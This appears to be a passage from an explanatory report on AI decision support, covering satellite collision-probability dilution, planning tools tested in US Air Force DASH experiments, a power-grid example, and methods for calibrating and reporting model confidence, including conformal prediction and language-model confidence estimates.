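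CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear how the chatbot went wrong. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up its conclusion, but the chatbot might instead have misread the manifest or relied on a misleading intercept. Claim tracing would probably have caught an invented cargo. It would have caught a misreading only if someone had compared the claim with the passage, and it would not have caught a misleading intercept. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for catching them, so nobody outside the military can say how often they happen.

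### When worse data make safety look more certain

Satellite operators usually know roughly how imprecise their tracking data are, but can still be falsely reassured by them. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) explain why in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*. Before two objects pass each other, the operator estimates how far apart they will be and how large the error could be. The standard method treats the true position as following a bell curve around the estimate. The collision probability is the share of the curve that lies over the small area where the objects would touch.

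Let D be the estimated miss distance, R the combined radius of the two objects, and S the standard deviation of the tracking error, assumed equal in both directions. When S is much larger than R, the collision probability is approximately:

p ≈ (R² / 2S²) × e^(−D² / 2S²)

The table uses a combined radius of 10 m and an estimated miss distance of 200 m, and applies the common rule of manoeuvring when the collision probability is above 1 in 10,000.

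| Tracking error (S) | Computed collision probability | Computed chance of safety | Manoeuvre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 in 140,000 | 99.9993% | No |
| 150 m | 1 in 1,100 | 99.91% | Yes |
| 500 m | 1 in 5,400 | 99.98% | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 20,000 | 99.995% | No |
| 5,000 m | 1 in 500,000 | 99.9998% | No |

With a 50 m error, the operator has good evidence that the objects will miss. With a 5,000 m error, the operator knows almost nothing about where they will pass, yet the computed chance of safety is the highest in the table, because the bell curve is so wide that hardly any of it lies over the collision area. Balch and colleagues call this effect probability dilution. It also works in reverse, so the computed risk of an impact can rise as observations improve, sometimes alarmingly, before it usually falls again. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison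 and colleagues, 2025) cites the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example.

If the tracking data are poor enough, the rule can never trigger a manoeuvre. Even if the estimate is a direct hit (D = 0), the computed probability cannot exceed about R² / 2S². For these two objects, that ceiling falls below the 1 in 10,000 threshold once the tracking error passes roughly 700 m. Balch and colleagues note that a NASA team monitored every approach with a collision probability above 1 in 10 million, but they question whether attention to small probabilities solves the problem. In this example, even a threshold of 1 in 10 million could not be reached once the tracking error passed about 22 km.

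Better tracking does not remove the danger either. Carpenter and colleagues simulated 10,000 predictions for two objects on an exact collision course, with a 10 m combined radius and a 100 m tracking error. In 2% of the predictions, the computed probability of collision was below 1 in 10,000. An operator who dismissed every prediction below that threshold, expecting to miss 1 collision in 10,000, would miss 1 in 50. By the same calculation, the operator would miss half with a 500 m error.

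Balch and colleagues prove that the problem extends well beyond satellites. Their false confidence theorem concerns methods that express uncertainty about a fixed but unknown quantity as a probability distribution. For any confidence level and any frequency, both below 100%, there is some false statement to which such a method gives at least that much confidence at least that often. One example is "the true value lies outside this interval", where the interval is tiny but contains the true value. The method almost always gives this statement high confidence because the interval is so small. In many fields nobody would care about such a contrived statement, but for satellites it amounts to "the objects will not collide", since a collision occupies a tiny area compared with the tracking error.

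The standard figure has a reasonable defence. Space is large, and most pairs of objects with poor tracking data miss each other, so a low probability may be a fair average over many close approaches. That might satisfy people who treat probability as a degree of belief. Carpenter and colleagues accept this reading only under an added assumption, which in the simplest case is that every true position was equally likely before the tracking data came in. Even then, applying a threshold to the figure does not limit the share of real collisions that an operator will dismiss, though many operators suppose it does.

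To get such a limit, Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen frequency, and manoeuvring if the regions overlap. Carpenter and colleagues similarly test whether the data can rule out a collision. Poor data cannot rule out much, so under either method they make it harder to conclude that the satellites are safe.

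The test raises more alarms than the usual probability at a given threshold. For the 200 m miss in the table, an operator who accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of dismissing a real collision would need a tracking error below about 45 m to dismiss the approach, so even the 50 m case could not be dismissed. However, Carpenter and colleagues found that their test outperforms the usual probability when missed collisions and false alarms are considered together. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025), a comparison using NASA data, also shows that the usual probability is systematically lower than the figure from such a test.

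A simpler safeguard is to set a maximum tracking error and not calculate a probability when the error exceeds it. In the 5,000 m case, the operator would see "not enough data" and a request for more tracking instead of the 99.9998% chance of safety that the standard calculation gives.

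## Producing and checking courses of action

Once the data has passed its checks, software can turn it into plans that someone could carry out. Most planning tools follow roughly the same steps. They take in a goal and some limits, generate candidate plans, reject those that break a limit, then simulate and rank the rest. A good tool also lists what each plan assumes.

### From a situation to a ranked list

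The goal has to be something the software can calculate, and the obvious measure is often too narrow. An ambulance service might want to reach the current caller as quickly as possible, but always sending the nearest ambulance can leave a district with none for the next emergency. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) describes an earlier method that also measures how prepared a region is for future calls. Someone still has to decide how much delay for the current caller is acceptable in exchange for better preparedness.

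Builders also have to separate hard constraints, which no plan may break, from preferences, which can be traded off against each other. If they enter a ban on strikes near hospitals as a 100-point penalty, the software will recommend such a strike whenever its estimated benefit exceeds 100 points.

Many limits exist only in written orders, and planners are starting to use language models to extract them. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by giving twenty models ten invented military crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and asking for a brief on the tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by planning experts. The best model got 62% of the items right. Overall, the models included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only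 33% of those they had to infer.

About six in ten failures were omissions, which left no wrong sentence for a reader to notice. The models did best on constraints but still missed more than a quarter of them, and software cannot reject a plan for breaking a constraint that nobody entered. No human staff took the test, so the scores do not show whether people would do better.

The software next generates between a handful and thousands of candidate plans, and ordinary code rejects those that break a hard constraint. Code can easily check whether an aircraft has enough fuel or whether a plan sends one ambulance to two places at once.

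Simulating how each surviving plan would turn out under different conditions takes longer. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes that for power grids, simulating more candidates improves safety but delays the answer. The simulator also needs testing. *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment* (2026) compared a simulated regional ambulance service with records of the real one and found that the differences were within commonly accepted bounds. This shows that the simulator reproduces the service as it runs now, but it is weaker evidence about a plan that would move half the ambulances, because the records contain nothing like it.

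Finally, the software ranks the plans and should state the assumptions behind each. A specific assumption, such as "the bridge is open", is more useful to a dispatcher than a general warning about uncertainty, because the dispatcher can phone someone to check it. Knowing which assumptions would change the ranking if false is even more useful.

### What builders can guarantee

Builders have four main ways to generate candidates, and many tools combine them.

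| Method | How it produces a plan | What builders can guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Follows instructions that people wrote in advance | The same plan for the same inputs | Nobody wrote a rule for this situation |
| Optimisation | Searches a mathematical model for the best score | The best plan in the model, or a limit on how far from the best it is | The model omits something important |
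| Reinforcement learning | Repeats what earned high rewards in a simulator | Nothing without a separate check | The real situation differs from the simulator |
| Language model | Writes a plan from documents and instructions | Nothing without a separate check | The plan omits or invents something |

Optimisation can give a precise guarantee. If the software finds a plan that costs 105 and proves that no plan can cost less than 100, the plan is at most 5% more expensive than the best one. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* found that AI typically does worse than optimisation on well-defined planning problems. However, AI can respond better when conditions change, such as when unexpected air defences appear along a planned route, because an optimised plan solves only the problem as it stood at the start.

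Reinforcement learning can also fail by teaching a model to do nothing. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) observes that this often happens with models trained to run power grids, because the usual arrangement of the grid is mostly satisfactory and improvements on it are rare.

A separate check can make up for some of the guarantees that a learned model lacks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a "shield" that simulates each action a learned model proposes. If any power line would exceed its limit, the shield searches a small set of safer actions and substitutes the one that changes the fewest controls. Its protection depends on how accurate the simulator is and on whether the set contains a safe action.

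The same kind of check works on a plan from any source. If a language model's plan passes, it obeys the hard constraints as reliably as an optimiser's plan, though it may be much worse in other respects. The check also depends on the data being correct, so a block on strikes against listed schools would not have protected the school in Minab.

Guarantees are harder to give for AI agents, which choose their own sources, use other software and remember earlier work. In June 2026 the US military launched Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* and concluded that they do not support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They think narrower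 claims are possible if testing methods mature, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission or that software blocks certain actions while it runs. A builder might then be able to promise that an agent will never task an aircraft beyond its fuel range, but not that 99.9% of its plans will be good.

### An overloaded power line

Suppose a power line can safely carry 100 megawatts but is forecast to carry 115 this evening, because a wind farm will be sending a lot of power towards a city. The grid operator can change the connections at a substation so that some of the power takes another route, which costs almost nothing. The operator can also pay power stations to change their output (redispatch), which is expensive.

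*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes two grid companies where staff still look for switching plans by hand, using their experience. They have to choose a plan before the main stages of redispatch planning, so software that recommended plans would have very little time to run.

In this invented case, the software generates four plans. One disconnects the overloaded line, which costs nothing but leaves a hospital dependent on a single line. That breaks a hard constraint, so the software rejects the plan. It simulates the other three under two scenarios.

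| Plan | Cost if wind matches the forecast (90% likely) | Cost if wind is stronger (10% likely) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch only | €0 | €150,000 | €15,000 |
| Switch, with a power station on standby | €12,000 | €60,000 | €16,800 |
| Redispatch only | €20,000 | €30,000 | €21,000 |

Switching alone has the lowest average cost (0.9 × €0 + 0.1 × €150,000 = €15,000). But in stronger wind the rerouted power would overload another line, and the operator would have to buy emergency cuts in generation at five times the cost of redispatch. Redispatch is the most expensive plan on average but the most robust, since it never costs more than €30,000.

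The ranking is sensitive to the 10% estimate. If the chance of stronger wind were 12%, the standby plan would have the lowest average cost, and above about 21%, redispatch would. Few forecasters could confidently tell 10% from 12%, so a tool that displayed only the top plan would not show how close the decision was.

An operator who faces this problem every night and can afford an occasional large bill might reasonably just switch. If stronger wind would cause a blackout instead of a large bill, redispatch would be the better choice. The standby plan is never the cheapest in hindsight, because switching is cheapest if the forecast is right and redispatch is cheapest if it is wrong. A test that counted only the cheapest plan in hindsight as correct would always mark the standby plan wrong, even when it was the best choice on the available evidence.

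Redispatch is also robust only to the two scenarios in the table. Neither includes a storm that brings down a line, and the software can warn only about scenarios that people choose to simulate.

### The DASH experiments

DASH, the series of US Air Force experiments, stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, and each of the 2025 experiments covered one. Software teams had about two weeks to build tools, and battle managers then worked through simulated problems with and without the tools.

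The DASH 1 experiment, in April 2025, focused on deciding which actions to consider, such as striking an enemy target or refuelling a friendly aircraft. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that staff using AI made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, and that the machines made about as many errors as people. The staff worked first without AI and then with it on a similar scenario, so practice may explain part of the gain.

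DASH 2, an Air Force wargame in July 2025, involved choosing a weapon for a known target. Major General Robert Claude said that AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts this at 400 times as many plans per minute. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* gives the Air Force's own figure, a sixteen-fold gain in speed. At either speed, someone still has to find the bad plans. If checking takes two minutes per plan, ten plans take 20 minutes, which is longer than people needed to write three.

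The bad plans in DASH 2 had subtle flaws. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for use in cloudy weather. Such a plan could pass every check on range, fuel and availability. Builders can add a constraint about cloud once someone notices the mistake. The Air Force estimated that a single correction would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

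DASH 3 followed in September 2025. Six companies and one military team built tools to generate complete courses of action, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled navy ship. The machines produced plans in less than a minute and, as noted earlier, 97% of the best machine's plans were viable, compared with 48% of people's.

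### How far to trust the 97%

The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, and picking the best tool after the test favours those that were lucky. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce viable plans 90% of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each. About three times in four, at least one tool will produce 29 or more viable plans, a score of about 97% or higher. Such luck could have inflated the top score by a few points, but it could not explain the 49-point gap between the machine and people.

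The test conditions also help explain why the AI tools outperformed the human planners. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the organisers deliberately took the planners outside their normal training and put them under stress, giving them an hour to solve the problems. Most had experience only in air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training who had never worked with electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data.

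The scenario was new to the machines as well, and both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages. But the company behind the 97% tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. In a real crisis, someone would have to do that work before the tool could start, and the machine's time of under a minute doesn't include it.

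Weather is another gap, and it caused the error that Claude described in DASH 2. According to the U.S. Air Force, the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. One participant described some of the AI plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point.

DASH 3 is good evidence that a tool with well-prepared data can outperform overloaded people working outside their speciality, a common situation in war, but it doesn't show that the tool would beat an experienced staff using its own systems. The 97% describes the machine's plans before anyone reviewed them, so it doesn't measure how many bad plans a reviewer would catch. John Ohlund, the Air Force colonel in charge, said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a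 plan that forces can execute.

*Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes tests of RAID, an older planning aid. The tests scored the results of simulated battles instead of the viability of plans, and the scores included progress towards the objective and losses on both sides. In nine pairs of runs with identical starting positions, RAID averaged 75.5 points and human staff 72.3, with a standard deviation of 10. Nine pairs are probably too few to rule out luck, but battle results are a more useful measure than viability.

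### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, MASH, that linked three tools from different companies. The first identified possible actions, the second matched each action with a weapon or other capability, and the third built a full course of action. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data analysis was still under way but early trends showed faster decisions. Neither article gives a viability figure. Because errors add up along the chain, three independent tools that were each right 97% of the time would produce error-free plans only about 91% of the time.

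In a later DASH round, in July, the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the exercise, a good test of whether a tool can take in a new hard constraint. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the tools sped up decisions, but gives no figures for speed or viability. As far as the public evidence shows, the 97% is still a single result from 2025.

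### One recommendation or several

A single recommendation suits a pilot who has seconds to avoid a collision. When there is more time, offering only one is a drawback, because a person who rejects it may have no other plan ready.

A ranked list is more useful when plans differ in ways that people value differently, as with the overloaded power line. GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a grid control room, offers operators several plans for preventing overloads, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). The tools in DASH 2 also produced ranked lists, often with reasons. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that the usual choice for investigating something would be a reconnaissance aircraft, but that a satellite might do the job without endangering the aircraft.

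A list of plans helps only if the plans differ in ways that matter. Ten routes that cross the same bridge will all fail if it is closed. Developers can require the plans to differ in some important respect, though the list may then include weaker ones. DASH compared people with and without tools. It did not compare lists with single recommendations, so its results do not show which format leads to better decisions.

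Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested a stricter design, in which people had to choose from actions that AI had selected. They recruited 1,600 people to play a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player put out one burning square while the fire spread at random to others. An AI model scored every burning square, and the player could choose only from those with scores close enough to the best.

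The researchers varied the threshold for closeness. At one extreme the AI in effect made the choice, and at the other the player could pick any burning square. Players did best with a fairly narrow set, performing about 30% better than people playing alone and 2.3% better than the AI alone. Most of the improvement over unaided people therefore came from the AI, but the players added something.

With this design, players do not have to make the difficult judgement of when to trust the AI. The same group had found similar benefits in classification tasks, where the AI offers a short list of possible answers. Some of that work used conformal prediction, a method for building lists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

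The best width can never do worse on average than the person or the AI alone, because the available widths include both extremes. But finding it takes many trials. Straitouri and colleagues propose a search that starts with many different widths and concentrates on the promising ones. This works because a small change in width changes the average result only slightly. They had data from 16,000 games, more than any hospital or military headquarters could collect from real emergencies. They acknowledge that a toy game may not represent real work, and that high-stakes uses would need added safeguards.

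A tool that does well on average can also fail disastrously in a particular case. If a planning tool's map omits a clinic, every option in a narrow set might be a strike that hits it, and the officer could not choose anything else. Builders could add a "none of these" button, but people would then have to judge when to distrust the AI, which the design was meant to make unnecessary. The experiment did not test such a button, but builders should include one for irreversible actions and measure how often people use it to reject good sets as well as bad ones.

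## Making stated confidence match results

An officer deciding how far to trust a planning tool's recommendation has to go by the confidence displayed with it, because the tool's average score does not show how reliable any single recommendation is. The displayed confidence helps only if it is calibrated. Engineers check calibration, and correct it where they can, using cases the model did not see in training.

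### Measuring the gap

Engineers group predictions with similar stated confidence and count how many in each group were correct. A reliability diagram plots the share correct in each group against the stated confidence. The points for a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

In this invented example, a system has made 1,000 predictions.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Errors expected | Actual errors | Share correct |
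|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 500 | 0.5 | 10 | 98% |
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 6 | 97% |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 36 | 82% |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 38 | 62% |
| Total | 1,000 | 90.5 | 90 | 91% |

In the top bin, the system made twenty times as many errors as its confidence implied. Slight underconfidence in the other bins cancels this out, so on average the system looks almost perfectly calibrated, with 90 errors where its confidence implied 90.5. An officer who acts only on 99.9% confidence would use only the top bin. On a reliability diagram, that bin's point would lie less than two percentage points below the diagonal, so few readers would notice the gap.

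The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and results, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, a_b is the share correct and c_b is the average stated confidence. For the table, this gives 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 2, or 1.95 percentage points.

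The ECE depends on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. With the common choice of ten equal-width bins, the 95% and 99.9% predictions fall into the same bin and their errors partly cancel, so the ECE drops to 1.15 points. With a single bin, it is 0.05 points. For high-risk uses, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 2 points and comes from the three lower bins.

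The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, needs no bins:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the stated probability that prediction i is correct, and y_i is 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. A lower score is better, and always stating 50% gives a score of 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

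The problem in the top bin barely affects the Brier score either. The system in the table scores 0.0691, and lowering its top confidence from 99.9% to the correct 98% improves the score only to 0.0689. The same change improves a logarithmic score, which averages −ln(the probability given to what happened), by about 8%. Developers of systems that give near-certain recommendations should still report the top bin separately, comparing actual errors with expected ones. Five hundred cases are enough to reveal an error rate twenty times too high, but far too few to confirm a rate of one in 1,000.

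### Correcting the confidence

Researchers found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no questions. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that newer networks were more accurate but overconfident. On one standard set of images, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an old five-layer design. This is probably because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident.

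Their remedy, temperature scaling, uses a single number. A network calculates a raw score for each possible answer before converting the scores to probabilities. Engineers divide all the scores by a temperature T, which they choose to fit the results on held-out cases. For a yes-or-no question, with z as the difference between the two scores:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

If z is 6.9, the confidence is 99.9% at T = 1 and about 97% at T = 2. Dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so the network's answers and accuracy don't change. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and it matched or beat more complicated methods on most tests.

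A single value of T cannot correct every pattern of errors, however. Lowering the confidence of the top bin in the table to 98% would require a T of about 1.8. That would also lower 95% confidence to 84%, although those predictions were right 97% of the time.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each stated confidence with the share of predictions at that level that were correct, but never lets a higher stated confidence become a lower corrected one. Where predictions at a higher confidence were right less often than those at a lower one, it merges neighbouring groups. For example, if 100 predictions at 80% confidence are right 86 times and 100 at 85% are right 82 times, both groups become 84%. In the table, accuracy already rises with confidence, so isotonic regression would replace the four levels with 98%, 97%, 82% and 62%.

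This flexibility makes the method more likely to overfit small samples. If the 50 most confident held-out predictions all happen to be correct, isotonic regression assigns 100% confidence to similar cases in future, which no finite test can justify. On the 110-layer network, the method reduced the ECE only to 5%.

A correction also depends on future cases resembling the held-out ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data changed. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an extreme example. Five models for detecting kidney disease, most of them corrected by isotonic regression, had ECEs of at most 2.2% on patients from the Indian hospital that supplied the training data, but between 68% and 76% on 97 patients from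 a Boston hospital.

Eniolade calls this a stress test. Seven of the 24 measurements were missing for the Boston patients, and the share with kidney disease was 24% instead of 62.5%. The models could hardly distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, and adjusting their confidence would not have fixed that.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Instead of correcting the confidence in one answer, builders can use conformal prediction to list answers that include the right one at a chosen rate. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

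1. Engineers set aside n cases with known answers that the model did not use in training.
2. They score how badly the model did on each. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉ as a threshold. Here a is the miss rate they will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
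4. For each new case, the software lists every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 cases and an accepted miss rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.7, the software lists every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 30%. For quantities, the method produces a range instead of a list. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies it to radiotherapy planning.

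*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof. If the new case comes from the same source as the n earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest k is therefore k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − a. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the lists become longer.

A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 cases. With 998, the formula gives rank ⌈999 × 0.999⌉ = 999, but there are only 998 scores. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general minimum as ⌈1/a⌉ − 1, where a is the allowed error rate. With fewer cases, the software can either list every possible answer, which is useless, or use the highest score it has, which gives a weaker guarantee, such as 99% with 99 cases.

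Even 999 cases are barely enough. The threshold is then the worst score, so one mislabelled case could make every list uselessly long. The 99.9% is also an average over all the sets of cases engineers might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the true success rate varies from set to set according to a Beta distribution. With 999 cases, there is a 37% chance that the true rate is below 99.9%, and a 5% chance that it is below 99.7%. With 100,000 cases, it would nearly always be between 99.88% and 99.92%.

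People can also misread the guarantee, which covers how often the list contains the right answer, not how often a single recommendation is right. A builder might decide to act only when the list has one entry. Suppose the software produces 10,000 lists, of which ten miss the right answer and 1,000 have a single entry. If all ten misses are among those 1,000, the builder's recommendations are wrong 1% of the time, even though the 99.9% guarantee holds.

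### When the average hides a failure

The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. At a US Army workshop described in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the computer scientist Aaron Roth pointed out that a group making up less than 5% of a population could have no correct lists under a 95% guarantee. At 99.9%, the same could happen to a group making up less than one case in 1,000.

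Zhong and colleagues looked for such failures in forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease would progress. Standard methods fell short for high-risk patients in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target. In one group of volunteers, ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 83% of the time for patients with the most severe symptoms. These patients were harder to predict, so ranges based on everyone were too narrow for them.

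Setting a separate threshold for each group can fix this, but each group then needs enough cases of its own. For a 99.9% target, that means 999 severely ill patients. Zhong and colleagues found that separate thresholds often made things worse for rare groups. They restored most of the coverage by reusing data more efficiently and falling back on the general threshold where necessary. For the severely ill patients, the resulting ranges were about twice as wide, which reflects the model's high uncertainty about them.

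According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), researchers have proved that, in general, no method can extend the guarantee to every individual for continuous data without further assumptions. Builders have to choose in advance which groups the guarantee will cover.

A change in the mix of cases can also break the guarantee. Suppose the lists contain the right diagnosis for 99% of patients with a common disease and 80% of those with a rare one. If 5% of patients have the rare disease, the lists are right 98% of the time. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the rare disease, they are right 89.5% of the time. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this effect and recommends reweighting the calibration cases if the new mix is known, or collecting new cases.

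Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020, set thresholds with records from the next few months, aiming for a 90% success rate, and tested the models on later records. Success rates fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 on another.

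Standard tests for changed data flagged all eight tasks, so they did not show which models had failed. Dependence on a single input was a better clue. Of the five models that relied most on one input, four lost more than 18 points, but the fifth was the one model that lost almost nothing. Engineers therefore need recent cases with known answers to check whether a guarantee still holds.

### Confidence from language models

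An image classifier calculates a probability for each label, but a language model that writes a plan does not automatically provide one for the whole plan. Builders can estimate one from the probabilities of the words, by asking the same question repeatedly, or by asking the model to state a number. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 variants of these methods for medical consultations. Sixteen need access to the model's internal values, so they cannot be used with most commercial models.

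Besides calibration, researchers measure ranking, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. If a model ranks well but is poorly calibrated, isotonic regression can correct its confidence figures while keeping their order. Poor ranking is a worse problem because the figures then contain little information about which answers are correct.

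**Word probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each. These probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, calculated them for answers from five open models, placing each answer in different contexts. The average was 15% when the answer followed only the question and 73% when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The ranking score also rose, from 57% to 76%. The models' stated confidence scored 70%, so the researchers' choice of context determined whether it looked better or worse than token probabilities.

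**Repeated sampling.** Token probabilities also split between different wordings of one answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Builders can avoid this by asking the model the same question many times, grouping the answers by meaning and using the largest group's share as the confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that this confidence closely matches accuracy for base models, which have learned only to predict text. If such a model's answers at 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time, lowering that confidence would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the gap.

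The good calibration disappeared after further training with rewards for following instructions. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer also removed it, probably because the model cannot predict its answer before it has done the reasoning. Commercial assistants have usually had this further training and often reason before answering, so their builders cannot assume they are as well calibrated as base models.

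Repeated sampling can still help with ranking. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table gives the average ranking scores.

| | Stated number, one answer | Stated number, eight answers | Agreement among eight answers | Both methods, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71% | 81% | 79% | 84% |
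| Science and engineering | 74% | 78% | 76% | 80% |
| Humanities | 69% | 73% | 71% | 75% |

The two methods combined, using two answers, beat either method alone using eight, which makes the combination attractive when each answer is slow or expensive. But agreement among eight answers cannot distinguish 99% from 99.9%, and a model that makes the same mistake every time appears 100% confident.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes the least effort of any method, but the results vary widely between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing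 at random and stating 25% confidence every time. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

On harder work, the stated numbers can be far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick unsolved geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. For the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average stated chance was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the model's Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% every time.

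The ranking score in that test was 71%, so the stated chances were still useful for choosing where to start. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. Because the model selected problems it predicted it would solve, the sample may contain unusually many overestimates.

Other tests suggest that the problem extends beyond research mathematics. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories answered questions with the relevant evidence buried in other material. They gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80 or more out of 100. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence gave no useful information about whether they were right.

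*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence rose from close to zero to as high as 60% when the answer was presented as the model's instead of the user's. A builder might therefore get a lower confidence figure by submitting the model's answer for checking as if a user had written it.

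Further training can improve confidence estimates. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training aimed at calibration reduced the Brier score on unfamiliar kinds of questions from 0.312 to 0.228, using token probabilities. The gain is real, but the final score is only slightly better than the 0.25 that results from always stating 50%.

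Given results like these, builders should display a language model's stated confidence as a probability only after correcting it using results from the same task, model and prompt. If the stated confidence ranks answers poorly on that task, there is little point in displaying it at all.

### What miscalibration costs a decision-maker

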